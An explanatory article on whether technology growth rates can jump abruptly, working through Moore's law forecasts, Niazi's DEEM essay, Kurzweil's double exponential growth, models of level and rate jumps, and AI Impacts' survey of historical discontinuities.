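# Discontinuous exponential growth: can the growth rate of a technology itself jump?

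## The rate constant and what trend extrapolation assumes

Discontinuous exponential growth is exponential growth whose rate changes abruptly. For example, a quantity that has grown 10% a year for decades might start to grow 20% or 3% a year, with little or no transition. The idea matters mainly to technology forecasters. Some technologies have improved by a roughly steady percentage each year for a long time, and forecasters often assume that the percentage will stay the same. If it can jump, a long record of steady growth is weaker evidence about future growth than it appears to be.

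### Growth rates and straight lines

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in every equal period of time. Something that starts at 100 and grows by 10% a year reaches 110 after one year and 121 after two, because the second year's 10% applies to 110. It doubles in about 7.3 years. After 20 years it reaches 673, compared with 300 if it had gained a flat 10 every year.

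The general formula for exponential growth is x = x₀eᵍᵗ, where x₀ is the starting value, t is the time elapsed and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The rate constant g, or growth rate, is the proportional gain per unit of time. Because the formula compounds continuously rather than once a year, a gain of 10% over a full year corresponds to a g of ln 1.1, or about 0.0953, slightly less than 0.10. The gap is wider for faster growth. A quantity that doubles every year gains 100% a year, but its g is about 0.693.

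The quantity has doubled when eᵍᵗ equals 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by g. In the example, 0.693 / 0.0953 gives the 7.3 years. The doubling time doesn't depend on the starting value, so at a given rate constant, growing from 50 to 100 takes as long as growing from 50 million to 100 million.

On an ordinary graph, exponential growth looks nearly flat at first and then rises steeply, which makes it hard to see whether the growth rate is changing. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic plot, on which equal vertical distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula gives ln x = ln x₀ + gt, which is a straight line with slope g. A straight line on a logarithmic axis therefore means a constant growth rate, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains, and a bend in the line means the rate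 has changed.

### Extending the line

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of forecasting methods, describes trend extrapolation as finding the line or curve that best fits the historical data, then continuing it into the future. The review adds that success depends on choosing a suitable curve.

For an exponential trend, the first step yields a level and a slope, both determined by the data for past years. The data do not determine the future slope, so the forecaster assumes, usually without stating it, that it will equal the past slope. Even a close fit shows only that g held steady over the years in the sample, and g can still change the year after.

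Assuming that the rate will stay constant is often reasonable, because whatever kept it steady for the last decade, such as a stream of engineering improvements or a market that pays for them, will often still be there next year. The forecasting consultancy TFI describes extrapolators as people who believe that large, inexorable forces drive the future in a continuous and reasonably predictable way. TFI objects that these forces can change, and that trends can then change rapidly and dramatically. It gives the example of the 1990s internet boom, when rising use of the network drove a rapid expansion of online businesses, which reversed when those businesses failed to make the expected profits.

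### Moore's forecast of 1965

The best-known exponential in technology is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of electronic components on a computer chip, or integrated circuit. Gordon Moore was directing the research laboratories of Fairchild Semiconductor, a maker of early integrated circuits, when the magazine *Electronics* asked him to forecast the industry's next ten years. He answered with *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965).

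Moore tracked the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each one costs less. But a more complex circuit is also more likely to contain a defect, and past some point the losses from defective chips exceed the savings. Moore put this number at 50 for 1965 and wrote that it had risen "at a rate of roughly a factor of two per year".

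Moore expected the rate to continue over the short term, "if not to increase". He called the longer term a bit more uncertain, but saw no reason why the rate should not stay "nearly constant for at least ten years". Trend extrapolation relies on this assumption, usually without stating it or setting a time limit. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, and he forecast 65,000 components on a chip by 1975.

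The evidence behind this was thin. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, recalled that his first data point was a single transistor Fairchild had introduced in 1959 and his last was a circuit of 50 to 60 components in 1965, with a few early chips in between. On a logarithmic plot the points fell close to a straight line, with about six doublings in six years, and he extended the line another ten years, a longer period than the data covered. His vertical axis counted doublings, and Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, remarked that this rather obscure scale made it hard to see that he was extrapolating from sixty components to sixty thousand.

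Moore's extrapolation still worked. The most complex chip he could plot for 1975 had about 32,000 components, half of what he had forecast. That is a small miss for exponential growth, because it means the number of components doubled nine times in ten years rather than the ten times he had expected.

### The revision of 1975

By 1975, ten more years of data lay close to Moore's old line, and refitting it would have given much the same slope. Moore, by then at Intel, the chip maker he had co-founded, instead broke the growth down into its sources in a conference talk, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975).

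Part of the increase came from bigger chips. The area of the die, the piece of silicon that holds one circuit, had grown about 20-fold since 1959. Thinner lines and narrower gaps between them had let manufacturers pack components about 32 times as densely. Together, these account for a 640-fold increase, but annual doubling over the sixteen years from 1959 comes to about 65,000-fold. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100, the largest of the three, to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that gave less of the surface to insulation and wiring and more to working components.

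When a quantity is the product of several factors, its growth rate is the sum of theirs, which makes the decomposition useful to a forecaster. Die area had supplied about 4.3 of the sixteen doublings, finer dimensions 5, and cleverness the remaining 6.7. If one factor stops growing, the quantity keeps growing exponentially, but its growth rate falls by that factor's share.

Moore thought that cleverness would soon stop contributing to growth. The densest chip on his chart was a charge-coupled device, or CCD, a memory that passes packets of electric charge from one storage cell to the next. It needs no electrical contacts inside the array, so its cells can be almost as close together as the manufacturing process allows. This left little wasted space to remove, and Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most one more factor of four. He saw no reason to expect a slowdown in the contributions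 from die area and finer dimensions. He therefore expected the curve to change slope within a few years, and by the end of the decade the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years".

The two years were a rounded figure. The surviving factors had supplied 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, one every 1.7 years. Moore later conceded that they had accounted for about 60% of the progress, but he had not trusted the data that far and had called it half. In terms of the formula, he had cut g from 0.69 a year to 0.35. (The eighteen months of many popular versions is neither of his forecasts. As The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* recounts, he attributed that number to his Intel colleague Dave House, who was estimating the growth of computer performance, to which faster transistors contribute as well as more numerous ones.)

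The Computer History Museum's *1965* explains the revision differently, saying that Moore lowered the rate after adding newer data with a larger share of microprocessors, which are less dense than memories. A shift in the mix of chips would make the change of slope partly an artefact of what Moore chose to count, while the loss of one source of growth is a change in the technology itself. Moore's own text attributes the revision to that loss, and his later accounts agree.

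Halving the rate constant does not halve the growth. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by 1,024 and doubling every two years multiplies it by 32, so the slower path ends at one thirty-second of the faster one. After twenty years the gap is itself 1,024-fold. The date of the change matters too, as some arithmetic from the 32,000 components of 1975 shows:

| Growth after 1975 | Components in 1980 | Components in 1985 | Growth over ten years |
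|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year throughout | 1.0 million | 33 million | 1,024-fold |
| Every year until 1980, then every two years | 1.0 million | 5.8 million | 181-fold |
| Every two years from 1975 | 181,000 | 1.0 million | 32-fold |

The middle row is close to Moore's 1975 forecast of several million components within ten years. He forecast a delay before the slope changed because he knew that Intel had a larger CCD memory almost ready to announce and another in development, and he expected these to keep the industry on the old line for a while. Then engineers discovered that alpha particles, a form of radiation emitted by the chips' own packaging, could erase the stored charge. CCDs were especially sensitive to this radiation, and the new memories never reached the market. The slope changed at once. "I knew too much," Moore wrote of the episode. He was right about the reason for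 the change and nearly right about the new rate, but he put the date about five years too late.

In 1975 Moore was still extrapolating trends, but in the factors behind the component count rather than in the count itself. He assumed that the trends in die area and finer dimensions would continue at the same rates. They largely did; by his estimate in 1995, the gain from finer lines had stayed on almost the same exponential for 35 years. But extrapolating the factors is no safer in principle than extrapolating the count. In the same talk he observed that silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut the dies, had grown about as fast as the dies and would probably continue to. A colleague later pointed out that this implied a wafer 57 inches across by the year 2000. The wafers in use when Moore told the story measured 300 millimetres, about 12 inches.

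Moore thus halved the growth rate in his own trend after ten years, while the data still lay near the old line. This may have been an occasional correction to an otherwise constant trend, or changes in rate may be a normal feature of how technologies grow. On the first view, one identifiable source of growth ran out and Moore put in a new rate, which lasted. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives an average doubling time of 2.03 years for microprocessors between 1971 and 2021. But an average over fifty years can obscure a good deal of variation, and Moore himself described the rate as changing. When an interviewer asked him, in Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, when it would change again, he replied that it "has changed a bit already". He said the doubling had taken eighteen months for a while, and he expected it to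 take four or five years once gains in density ended. When progress slowed in the 2010s, Brian Krzanich, a later head of Intel, cited the 1975 revision as a precedent and, as quoted in Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, called the slowdown "a natural part of the history of Moore's law".

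## The argument that the rate constant can jump

Moore changed the rate in his forecast once, for a specific reason. Sarfaraz Niazi makes a much broader claim in *On the Death of Moore's Law*, an undated essay on his personal website. He argues that a technology's rate constant can change abruptly, up or down, and that the change can't be predicted from the past trend. He calls this view the Discontinuous Exponential Evolution Model (DEEM).

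*Sarfaraz Niazi*, his profile at the University of Illinois Chicago, describes Niazi as an expert in biopharmaceutical manufacturing who has published over 100 research articles, as well as books on subjects from biotechnology to poetry. Forecasting is not his field. His piece on Moore's law is a personal essay of a few hundred words with one chart. He fits no data and gives no equation, so DEEM is a model only in a loose sense, and nobody could test it as it stands. The reasoning is still worth following closely because it contains several claims about growth rates, some much easier to defend than others.

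### Niazi's argument

Niazi starts from the view that Moore's law has ended. He thinks chipmakers have reached a limit, and that squeezing more circuitry into the same space would take nanotubes or biological molecules in place of transistors. He concludes that forecasters need a new basis for their models. His argument for DEEM has four steps:

1. Technology affects its own growth. New tools make new technology possible, and that technology can produce better tools.
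2. The rate constant is therefore not constant. It can rise abruptly, which Niazi calls a spike, or fall abruptly, which he calls a nadir.
3. Earlier trends gave no hint of the great spikes of the past.
4. So past growth does not predict future growth. Nobody can model the feedback either, because it leads to technologies that nobody foresaw.

Niazi gives three examples of spikes. In the 1960s, President Kennedy's commitment to reach the moon brought billions of dollars into technology, and Niazi sees the benefits in "just about every technology around us". The second example is the discovery of DNA, which changed the course of biotechnology. He presumably means the double helix, which Watson and Crick described in 1953, since chemists had known of the molecule since the nineteenth century. The third example comes from human evolution rather than technology. A sudden growth of the cerebral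 cortex, the outer layer of the brain, let *Homo sapiens* overtake other human species that had languished for more than two million years.

The move from the first step to the second is weak, because feedback alone does not make a growth rate jump, or even change. A savings account has feedback, since interest earns interest, but it grows exponentially at a fixed rate. For the rate to jump, something has to change the strength of the feedback abruptly, and Niazi doesn't explain what would. In the moon programme, the cause was a president's political decision to spend money, rather than better tools producing better tools.

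Another problem is that none of the examples includes a growth rate. To show that g rose in the 1960s, Niazi would have to pick a measurable quantity, such as the number of components on a chip or the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit, and compare its yearly rate of change before and after, but he doesn't. The moon programme may well have produced many useful inventions without changing how fast any particular technology improved.

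Even if nobody could have foreseen these events, growth rates may still be predictable, because a steady trend can consist of a long series of surprises. No one in 1959 could have listed the inventions that would make chips denser over the next sixteen years, yet the number of components on a chip doubled about once a year throughout. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil makes this point about technology in general. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he writes that every point on his growth curves represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and finds it remarkable that such chaotic processes result in smooth exponential trends. For Niazi's third step to support his fourth, the surprises would have to be large enough, or rare enough, not to average out. The discovery of the double helix might be that large. But Niazi chose his examples in hindsight for being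 spectacular, so we can't use them to estimate how often a surprise affects a growth rate.

### Double exponential growth

Niazi acknowledges that growth whose rate changes already has a name, double exponential growth. Kurzweil, its best-known advocate, defines it as growth in which "the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially". It is part of what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each stage of a biological or technological evolutionary process supplies more capable methods for the next, so progress speeds up. In this account, the process also attracts more resources as it becomes more cost-effective, and this second feedback loop makes the growth rate itself rise.

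As evidence from computing, Kurzweil plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points curved upward on a logarithmic axis. By his account, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

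He also wrote the feedback out as equations, which make it easier to see where a changing rate would come from. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a speed proportional to V. Knowledge then grows at a speed proportional to itself:

dW/dt = cW

The solution is an ordinary exponential with rate constant c. So with feedback alone, the growth rate never changes.

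Next he adds N, the amount spent on computing, and makes the speed of learning proportional to N times V:

dW/dt = cNW

Now the rate constant g equals cN. If spending grows exponentially, g grows exponentially along with it, and the growth of W and V is double exponential. (The solution Kurzweil printed has a slip in it. Its exponent contains t², which would make g rise by an equal amount each year, not by an equal percentage.)

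The formula he fitted to the data is a true double exponential, but its rate constant, g, grows by only about 1.2% a year. Over the century, g rises to 3.4 times its starting value, and the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000.

Kurzweil makes another claim that is easily confused with this one: the "rate of progress" doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. Here the rate of progress is a speed, an amount of progress per year. If that speed doubles every decade, growth is an ordinary exponential with a constant g of 0.069, which by itself would give about 14,800 years of progress over the century. Only Kurzweil's further claim that the acceleration is speeding up too makes the growth double exponential.

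In Kurzweil's account the rate never jumps. He predicts a "singularity", a time when technology changes so fast that history seems to break, but he insists that mathematically "there is no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth rates stay finite. Each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off, and a new technology takes over as the old one approaches its limit. He counts five technologies in the history of computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law, which describes the fifth, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. In his view these successive S-curves add up to one smooth, accelerating curve.

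Niazi objects that double exponential growth assumes changes in the rate are "cumulative", when in reality they can be "additive or deductive". He seems to mean that in Kurzweil's scheme each rise in the rate builds on the last and the rate never falls, while in DEEM the rate can rise or fall.

This mixes two disagreements, one about direction and one about abruptness. A growth rate that fell gradually from 10% to 5% over thirty years would contradict Kurzweil without any discontinuity, and a discontinuity could also be a lasting jump upward, say from 10% to 20%. Moore's 1975 revision supports Niazi on direction, since the growth rate of the component count did fall. Kurzweil could reply that he tracks computing power per dollar, which depends on more than component counts.

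The two views on abruptness are closer than they look, because the equation g = cN lets g jump whenever spending, N, does. Kurzweil assumes that spending rises smoothly, but if a government doubled N overnight, g would double too, and if it later cut N back, g would fall back. This is one way to explain Niazi's moon-programme example. Kurzweil's summary of the record, with doubling times of three years, then two, then one, could also describe a rate that jumped in 1950 and again in 1966 and held steady in between. His smooth formula gives average doubling times of about 2.8 years for the first period and 2.0 for the second, so the smooth curve and the jumps fit about equally well at this level of detail.

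### Niazi's chart

Niazi's chart has three curves. The lowest is ordinary exponential growth at 10% a year, the middle is double exponential growth, and the top is DEEM, which he constructs by adding a bump of "an additional 10%" to the double exponential every five years.

Niazi's description of the middle curve contains a significant error. He writes that the rate itself changes by 10%, which should take it from 10% a year to 11%, then to 12.1%, and so on. But he gives the figure as 10.1%, which is only a 1% change in the rate. The table shows both readings over twenty years. In it, each bump adds ten percentage points of growth for one year, in years 5, 10, 15 and 20, although Niazi doesn't specify whether bumps are temporary or permanent.

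| Yearly growth rate | Growth over 20 years, no bumps | Growth over 20 years, with bumps |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 10% | 6.7-fold | 9.5-fold |
| 10%, 10.1%, 10.2% and so on (the rate grows 1% a year) | 8.1-fold | 11-fold |
| 10%, 11%, 12.1% and so on (the rate grows 10% a year) | 134-fold | 180-fold |

If the rate grows by 10% a year, nearly all the extra growth comes from smooth acceleration. Replacing a constant rate with a double exponential multiplies the final figure by 20, and adding the bumps multiplies it by only another 1.3. A chart meant to illustrate discontinuous growth would mostly show the smooth acceleration Kurzweil describes, in a far more extreme form than his own, with the quantity more than doubling annually by year 26. Kurzweil's fit to a century of computing, with g growing by 1.2% a year, is much closer to the middle row.

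In that middle row, the bumps raise the total by about 40% and the acceleration raises it by about 20%. So if Niazi intended the 10.1%, the chart supports his point that occasional bumps can matter more than a slow drift in the rate. But it supports the point only as arithmetic, because he chose the size and frequency of the bumps himself.

### Spikes on schedule

The bumps also fit poorly with the rest of the argument. Spikes are supposed to be unforeseeable, but the chart has one every five years, all the same size. This is perhaps forgivable, since anyone who draws such a curve has to put the spikes somewhere, and regular spacing makes the chart easy to read.

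The missing nadirs are harder to excuse, because Niazi complains that double exponential growth lets the rate change in only one direction, and then draws a curve on which the rate never falls. This makes DEEM look like a reason to expect faster growth, and he concludes from the chart that growth "can skyrocket". Suppose instead that a quantity grows 10% a year, except in years 5 and 15, when it grows 20%, and years 10 and 20, when it doesn't grow. After twenty years it has grown 6.6-fold, compared with 6.7-fold at a constant 10%. Jumps in both directions make the path uneven, but they give no reason to expect it to end higher.

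Near the end of the essay, Niazi writes, "If Moore's Law is dead, we know that a spike is coming." Nothing in DEEM supports this prediction. In his terms, the end of Moore's law is a nadir, and if the changes are unpredictable, another nadir or decades of slow growth could come next. The prediction would make sense coming from Kurzweil, who believes that a new technology takes over whenever an old one is exhausted, but Niazi says forecasters can't rely on that kind of regularity. He is more cautious in his last sentence, where he suggests that we should be slower to call an observation a law and should perhaps call it a hypothesis.

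### Three claims of different strength

Some of these difficulties come from treating three claims as one, although they need different evidence. The weak claim is that growth rates can change. The middle claim is that nobody can use the trend to predict the changes. The strong claim is that nobody can model them at all.

Hardly anyone disputes the weak claim. Moore acted on it in 1975, and so does Kurzweil (2020) in *celebrating*, an anniversary selection of his essays, where he warns that "the last 20 years are not a good guide to the next 20 years". His warning is very similar to Niazi's, but he still forecasts the next decades from a formula because he thinks the rate changes in a regular way. Examples of changing rates therefore count only against the assumption that g is fixed, and don't favour DEEM over double exponential growth.

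Whether the middle claim is true depends on how the rate changes. A gradual change is visible in the data. Kurzweil noticed that his points curved upward, and a forecaster can extend such a curve. But an abrupt change may not be visible beforehand. Nothing in Moore's component counts in 1975 showed that their slope was about to halve, and he foresaw the change only by looking at the sources of the growth.

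So the middle claim, when it holds, is about one forecasting method, trend extrapolation, and other evidence may still give some warning. How serious a problem it is for extrapolation depends on how often abrupt changes happen. If they happen once a century, a five-year forecast period will usually contain none, but if they happen once every five years, as in Niazi's chart, it will usually contain at least one.

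Niazi supports the strong claim, that the feedback is "not model-able", by arguing that a model can't predict growth in areas that nobody has predicted. This is true of the content of future technology, but a forecaster of growth rates doesn't need to know what the next invention will be, just as an insurer doesn't need to know whose house will burn down. Suppose that spikes arrive at random, with a 20% chance each year. Nobody can tell when the next one will come, but the chance of at least one in the next five years is about 67%. Forecasters can build such chances into a model, and they can also describe jumps after the fact. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) models the growth of Intel's chips in phases, each with its own rate constant. Both this description and Niazi's chart are models of a discontinuous rate, although a description of past phases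 doesn't show when the next will begin.

The strong claim could still hold if the jumps were so erratic in frequency and size that past ones could not be used to predict future ones. Niazi gives no evidence that they are. He recommends DEEM as "a more realistic view of the change coming in technology", but it could not predict that change if jumps were this erratic, because a model that allows jumps of any size, in either direction, at any time is compatible with every possible future.

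## Three kinds of jump: in the level, briefly in the rate, lastingly in the rate

Niazi's chart adds a bump to a growth curve every five years, but he doesn't say whether each bump raises the growth rate for one year or permanently. Over twenty years the two readings give very different totals. A quantity can also jump without any lasting change in its growth rate, as when a firm doubles its factory space by buying a competitor and then expands at its old rate. People call all three of these jumps, but evidence for one kind is often not evidence for another.

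### Gaps, steep stretches and kinks

Let y = ln x, the height of the quantity x on a logarithmic plot, so that the growth rate g is the slope, dy/dt.

A level jump changes y by an amount J all at once and leaves g unchanged. The plot shows a gap between two parallel lines. At every later date, x is eᴶ times what it would otherwise have been. For the firm that doubles its factory space, J is ln 2, or about 0.69.

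In a rate spike, g rises to g + h for w years and then returns to its old value. The line is steeper for those w years and then resumes its former slope, above its old path. A rate nadir works the same way with a negative h. The line flattens or falls, then resumes its former slope below its old path.

In a rate step, g changes by h and stays at the new value. The plot has a kink but no gap, and the new line then moves steadily away from the old one. After t years, x is eʰᵗ times what the old trend would have given. This ratio keeps growing for as long as the new rate lasts, whereas after a level jump or a spike it stays fixed.

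A spike adds an extra h to y every year for w years, so it multiplies the level by eʰʷ. The final level depends only on the product hw. An extra 0.69 for one year doubles the quantity, as does an extra 0.069 for ten years or a level jump with a J of 0.69. Someone who measures the quantity once every ten years could see the same pattern in all three cases, an interval with twice the usual growth factor and the old slope on either side. Telling them apart takes several measurements within the w years. In practice, a level jump in a technology is probably always a very short spike, since even the fastest change takes some time.

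A spike is also hard to distinguish from a step while it is happening. Five years after the growth rate doubles, the plot looks the same whether the new rate will last another year or another century.

Niazi's claim is about the rate constant, so spikes, nadirs and steps in the rate are evidence for it, but a jump in level alone is not. An invention can put a technology decades ahead of its trend without changing its percentage rate of improvement.

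### Twenty years at 10%

The table shows how much the difference matters for a quantity that normally grows 10% a year.

| Growth path | Growth over 20 years | Growth rate in year 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% throughout | 6.7-fold | 10% |
| 20% in years 5, 10, 15 and 20, otherwise 10% | 9.5-fold | 10% |
| No growth in years 5, 10, 15 and 20, otherwise 10% | 4.6-fold | 10% |
| Rate rises by ten points for good after years 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 80-fold | 50% |
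| Rate falls to 5% for good after year 10 | 4.2-fold | 5% |

A one-year spike from 10% to 20% multiplies the level by 1.2 / 1.1, or about 1.09. (In the formula, h is ln 1.2 − ln 1.1, about 0.087, and w is 1.) Four spikes multiply it by 1.42, so the quantity grows 9.5-fold instead of 6.7-fold. If the same ten-point rises last, the quantity spends five years each at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and its final level is more than eight times the level reached with the spikes.

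A year without growth divides the level by 1.1 relative to the trend, which slightly outweighs the gain from a spike, so equal numbers of the two nearly cancel. A single lasting fall in the growth rate to 5% halfway through the 20 years lowers the final level more than four separate years without growth do, and it continues to slow growth after year 20.

The timing of a spike doesn't change the total, since multiplying by 1.09 has the same effect in year 5 as in year 19. An upward step produces more growth the earlier it comes. A lasting rise from 10% to 20% gives 25-fold growth over the twenty years if it comes after year 5, but only 10-fold if it comes after year 15.

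### Hyperbolic growth

A growth rate can also rise without jumping. It does so in Kurzweil's double exponential and, more extremely, in hyperbolic growth. In hyperbolic growth, as *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) describes, the growth rate g is proportional to the size x of whatever is growing, so g = kx and dx/dt = kx².

Suppose a quantity x starts at 100 with a growth rate g of 0.10 per year, and g rises in proportion to x, so that g is 0.20 when x reaches 200 and 0.40 when it reaches 400. The first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many of them fit into ten years. The solution is x = x₀ / (1 − g₀t), where x₀ and g₀ are the initial values, and x goes to infinity at t = 1/g₀. No physical quantity can do this, so every hyperbolic fit must fail by the date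 at which it goes to infinity.

A hyperbola's growth rate rises smoothly along the whole curve, but it can seem to jump because the curve looks nearly flat for a long time on an ordinary graph and then shoots up. *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017), which fits hyperbolas to world population and economic output, gives a simple test for this kind of growth. If the reciprocal, 1/x, falls in a straight line over a wide enough range of data, the growth is hyperbolic, just as a straight line for ln x indicates exponential growth.

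With few data points, a hyperbola can look like a series of rate steps. Someone who measured the example above only at the start and after 5, 7.5 and 8.75 years would find average values of g of 0.14, 0.28 and 0.55, and could reasonably draw three straight segments with two kinks. It is just as easy to mistake a few upward steps, each larger than the last, for a smooth acceleration.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes exponential and hyperbolic growth with one equation, dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is the growing quantity and r measures how strongly its size feeds back into its growth. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is larger, growth is hyperbolic, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. Double exponential growth lies between the two and follows a slightly different equation, dA/dt = A log(A). Economists call the exponential case a knife-edge because r seems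 very unlikely to equal exactly 1.

Trend extrapolation assumes the knife-edge case, but a small departure of r from 1 causes little error for a long time. With r at 1.05, each doubling of the quantity raises its growth rate by only 3.5%, so the rate takes twenty doublings to double. A forecaster looking a few doublings ahead could safely ignore that. The knife-edge argument also applies only where a quantity's own size drives its growth, which may not be true of a technology whose progress depends mainly on outside funding.

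Forecasters have several other smooth curves to choose from. For 800 years of data on small arms, *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) sets up four models, none of which contains a jump. One is a plain exponential, and in the other three the growth rate rises linearly, quadratically or exponentially.

### AI Impacts' search for discontinuities

AI Impacts, a research group, went looking for abrupt progress in the history of technology because it wanted to know how likely abrupt progress in AI is. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports the results for 37 trends, from the size of ships to the temperatures at which materials superconduct. (The count is 38 in later parts of the same post.)

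The group measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a performance measure that stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the development is a 95-year discontinuity. The group called discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. It called a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

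Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities. They include the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as effective as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as effective. The nuclear weapons of 1945 were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. Another five events caused moderate, robust discontinuities. A further 48 put some trend at least ten years ahead of its expected course, but the trends were too short, sparse or noisy for this to be clearly remarkable.

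About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity. This share can't be generalized to all technologies, because AI Impacts chose cases that looked likely to have discontinuities. It collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, and then looked for data. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project's main page, therefore describes the findings as a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are in similar trends. Even in this selection, large, robust discontinuities averaged only about one per trend per thousand years. Several trends, such as the performance of particle accelerators and chess programs, had no discontinuity of even ten years.

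Measuring jumps in years makes trends hard to compare. On an exponential trend, a level jump of J is worth J/g years, so a sudden doubling is worth one doubling time. A small advance in a slow trend can be worth centuries. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* lists a 307-year discontinuity for Rouen Cathedral, which in 1876 became the tallest freestanding structure then standing by less than four metres. In a fast trend, a very large advance may be worth too few years to count as a discontinuity. When the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a new chip would have needed about a thousand times the expected number to be ten years ahead. The absence of discontinuities in a fast-moving technology is therefore weaker evidence of smooth progress than it appears.

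### Discontinuities and the growth rate

Years ahead of trend is mainly a measure of the level, but Grace also looked at the rates. By her rough count, progress sped up or slowed down fairly sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in all but one of these a sharp change came together with a discontinuity. She concludes that if the relationship is real, a discontinuity is a sign that more fast progress is likely to follow, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. AI Impacts gives figures for some of the changes:

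| Trend | Around the time of | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest superconducting temperature | A new ceramic material, 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Airspeed record | The Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Land speed record | The first jet-propelled vehicle | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Book production in Western Europe | The printing press | Doubling in 104 years | Doubling in 43 years |

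Only the last row gives proportional growth rates. The others give speeds, in units per year, which overstate the change in g when the level has also jumped. For example, the superconducting record went from around 30 kelvin to over 90 in about a year. A gain of 0.41 kelvin a year is about 1.4% of 30, and a gain of 5.7 kelvin a year is about 6.3% of 90, so when the speed rose fourteenfold, the growth rate rose four or five times, which is still a very large change.

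Discontinuities and rate changes coincide partly because of the method. At 5.7 kelvin a year, one year's progress equals nearly 14 years at the old pace, so the next record would have counted as a moderate discontinuity even if the level had never jumped. AI Impacts also waited until the third point of a new, faster trend before changing the baseline, so it compared the first record or two after a rate step with the old rate.

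The coincidence is not all artefact, though, because a leap of about 60 kelvin in a year is far more than even the new rate would produce. In this case the level and the rate both jumped. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, suggests that the first version of a new technology is almost always of little practical value and that the technology then improves very quickly, though he says he has not checked this rigorously. On a measure of practical value, this pattern would appear as a change of rate with hardly any jump in level.

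The Egyptian pyramids are Grace's clearest example of a discontinuity that began a change in the growth rate. The record height for a structure took seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13. Then, around 2650 BC, the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres, about 9,000 years ahead of the trend. Four more pyramids broke the record in turn, raising it to 146.5 metres within about a century. Grace writes that the more basic event seems to be the change in the growth rate, and that the Djoser discontinuity was just the start of it.

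The new rate didn't last. Builders put up nothing taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later, and nothing more than 20% taller until the Eiffel Tower in 1889. Over the whole period, the pyramids are a rate spike. The record height grew by about 0.014% a year before them, about 2.4% a year for a century, and less than 0.005% a year afterwards. With h at about 0.024 and w at 100, hw is 2.4, and e to the power 2.4 gives the elevenfold rise from 13 metres to 146.5. Someone with only one measurement per thousand years would see this rise as a level jump. An Egyptian forecaster who had watched several pyramids go up would have had good reason to call it a rate step.

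### Jumps that depend on the curve

Judging whether a technology is ahead of its trend requires deciding what the trend was. AI Impacts expected trends to be linear or exponential unless they were very clearly something else, and generally did not search for better-fitting curves. This is a sensible default for a survey of many technologies, but some of the jumps depend on it.

Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent study, shows how much the choice of model can matter. Sempere examined record times for travelling around the Earth. When he extrapolated the time itself, Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit was one year ahead of the trend, which is hardly a discontinuity, but when he extrapolated the logarithm of the time, it was 27.5 years ahead. The first method would eventually predict negative travel times. He concludes that "whether any point is a discontinuity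 depends on which model we use".

The choice of data has a similar effect. The Eiffel Tower is about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest freestanding structures that existed at the time. The second trend is much steeper because it includes a run of new records shortly before the tower, which were possible because several old spires had been damaged or lost.

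Ships are the hardest case. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) covers the largest battleships of Britain's Royal Navy from 1637 to 1876, using an old measure of cargo capacity calculated from a ship's length and width. The group treated the growth as linear until 1804 and exponential after that. Eleven ships were at least ten years ahead of this trend. The *Queen* of 1839 was 41 years ahead, and the *Warrior* of 1860 was 77. A second series, for the ships' weight, had six discontinuities.

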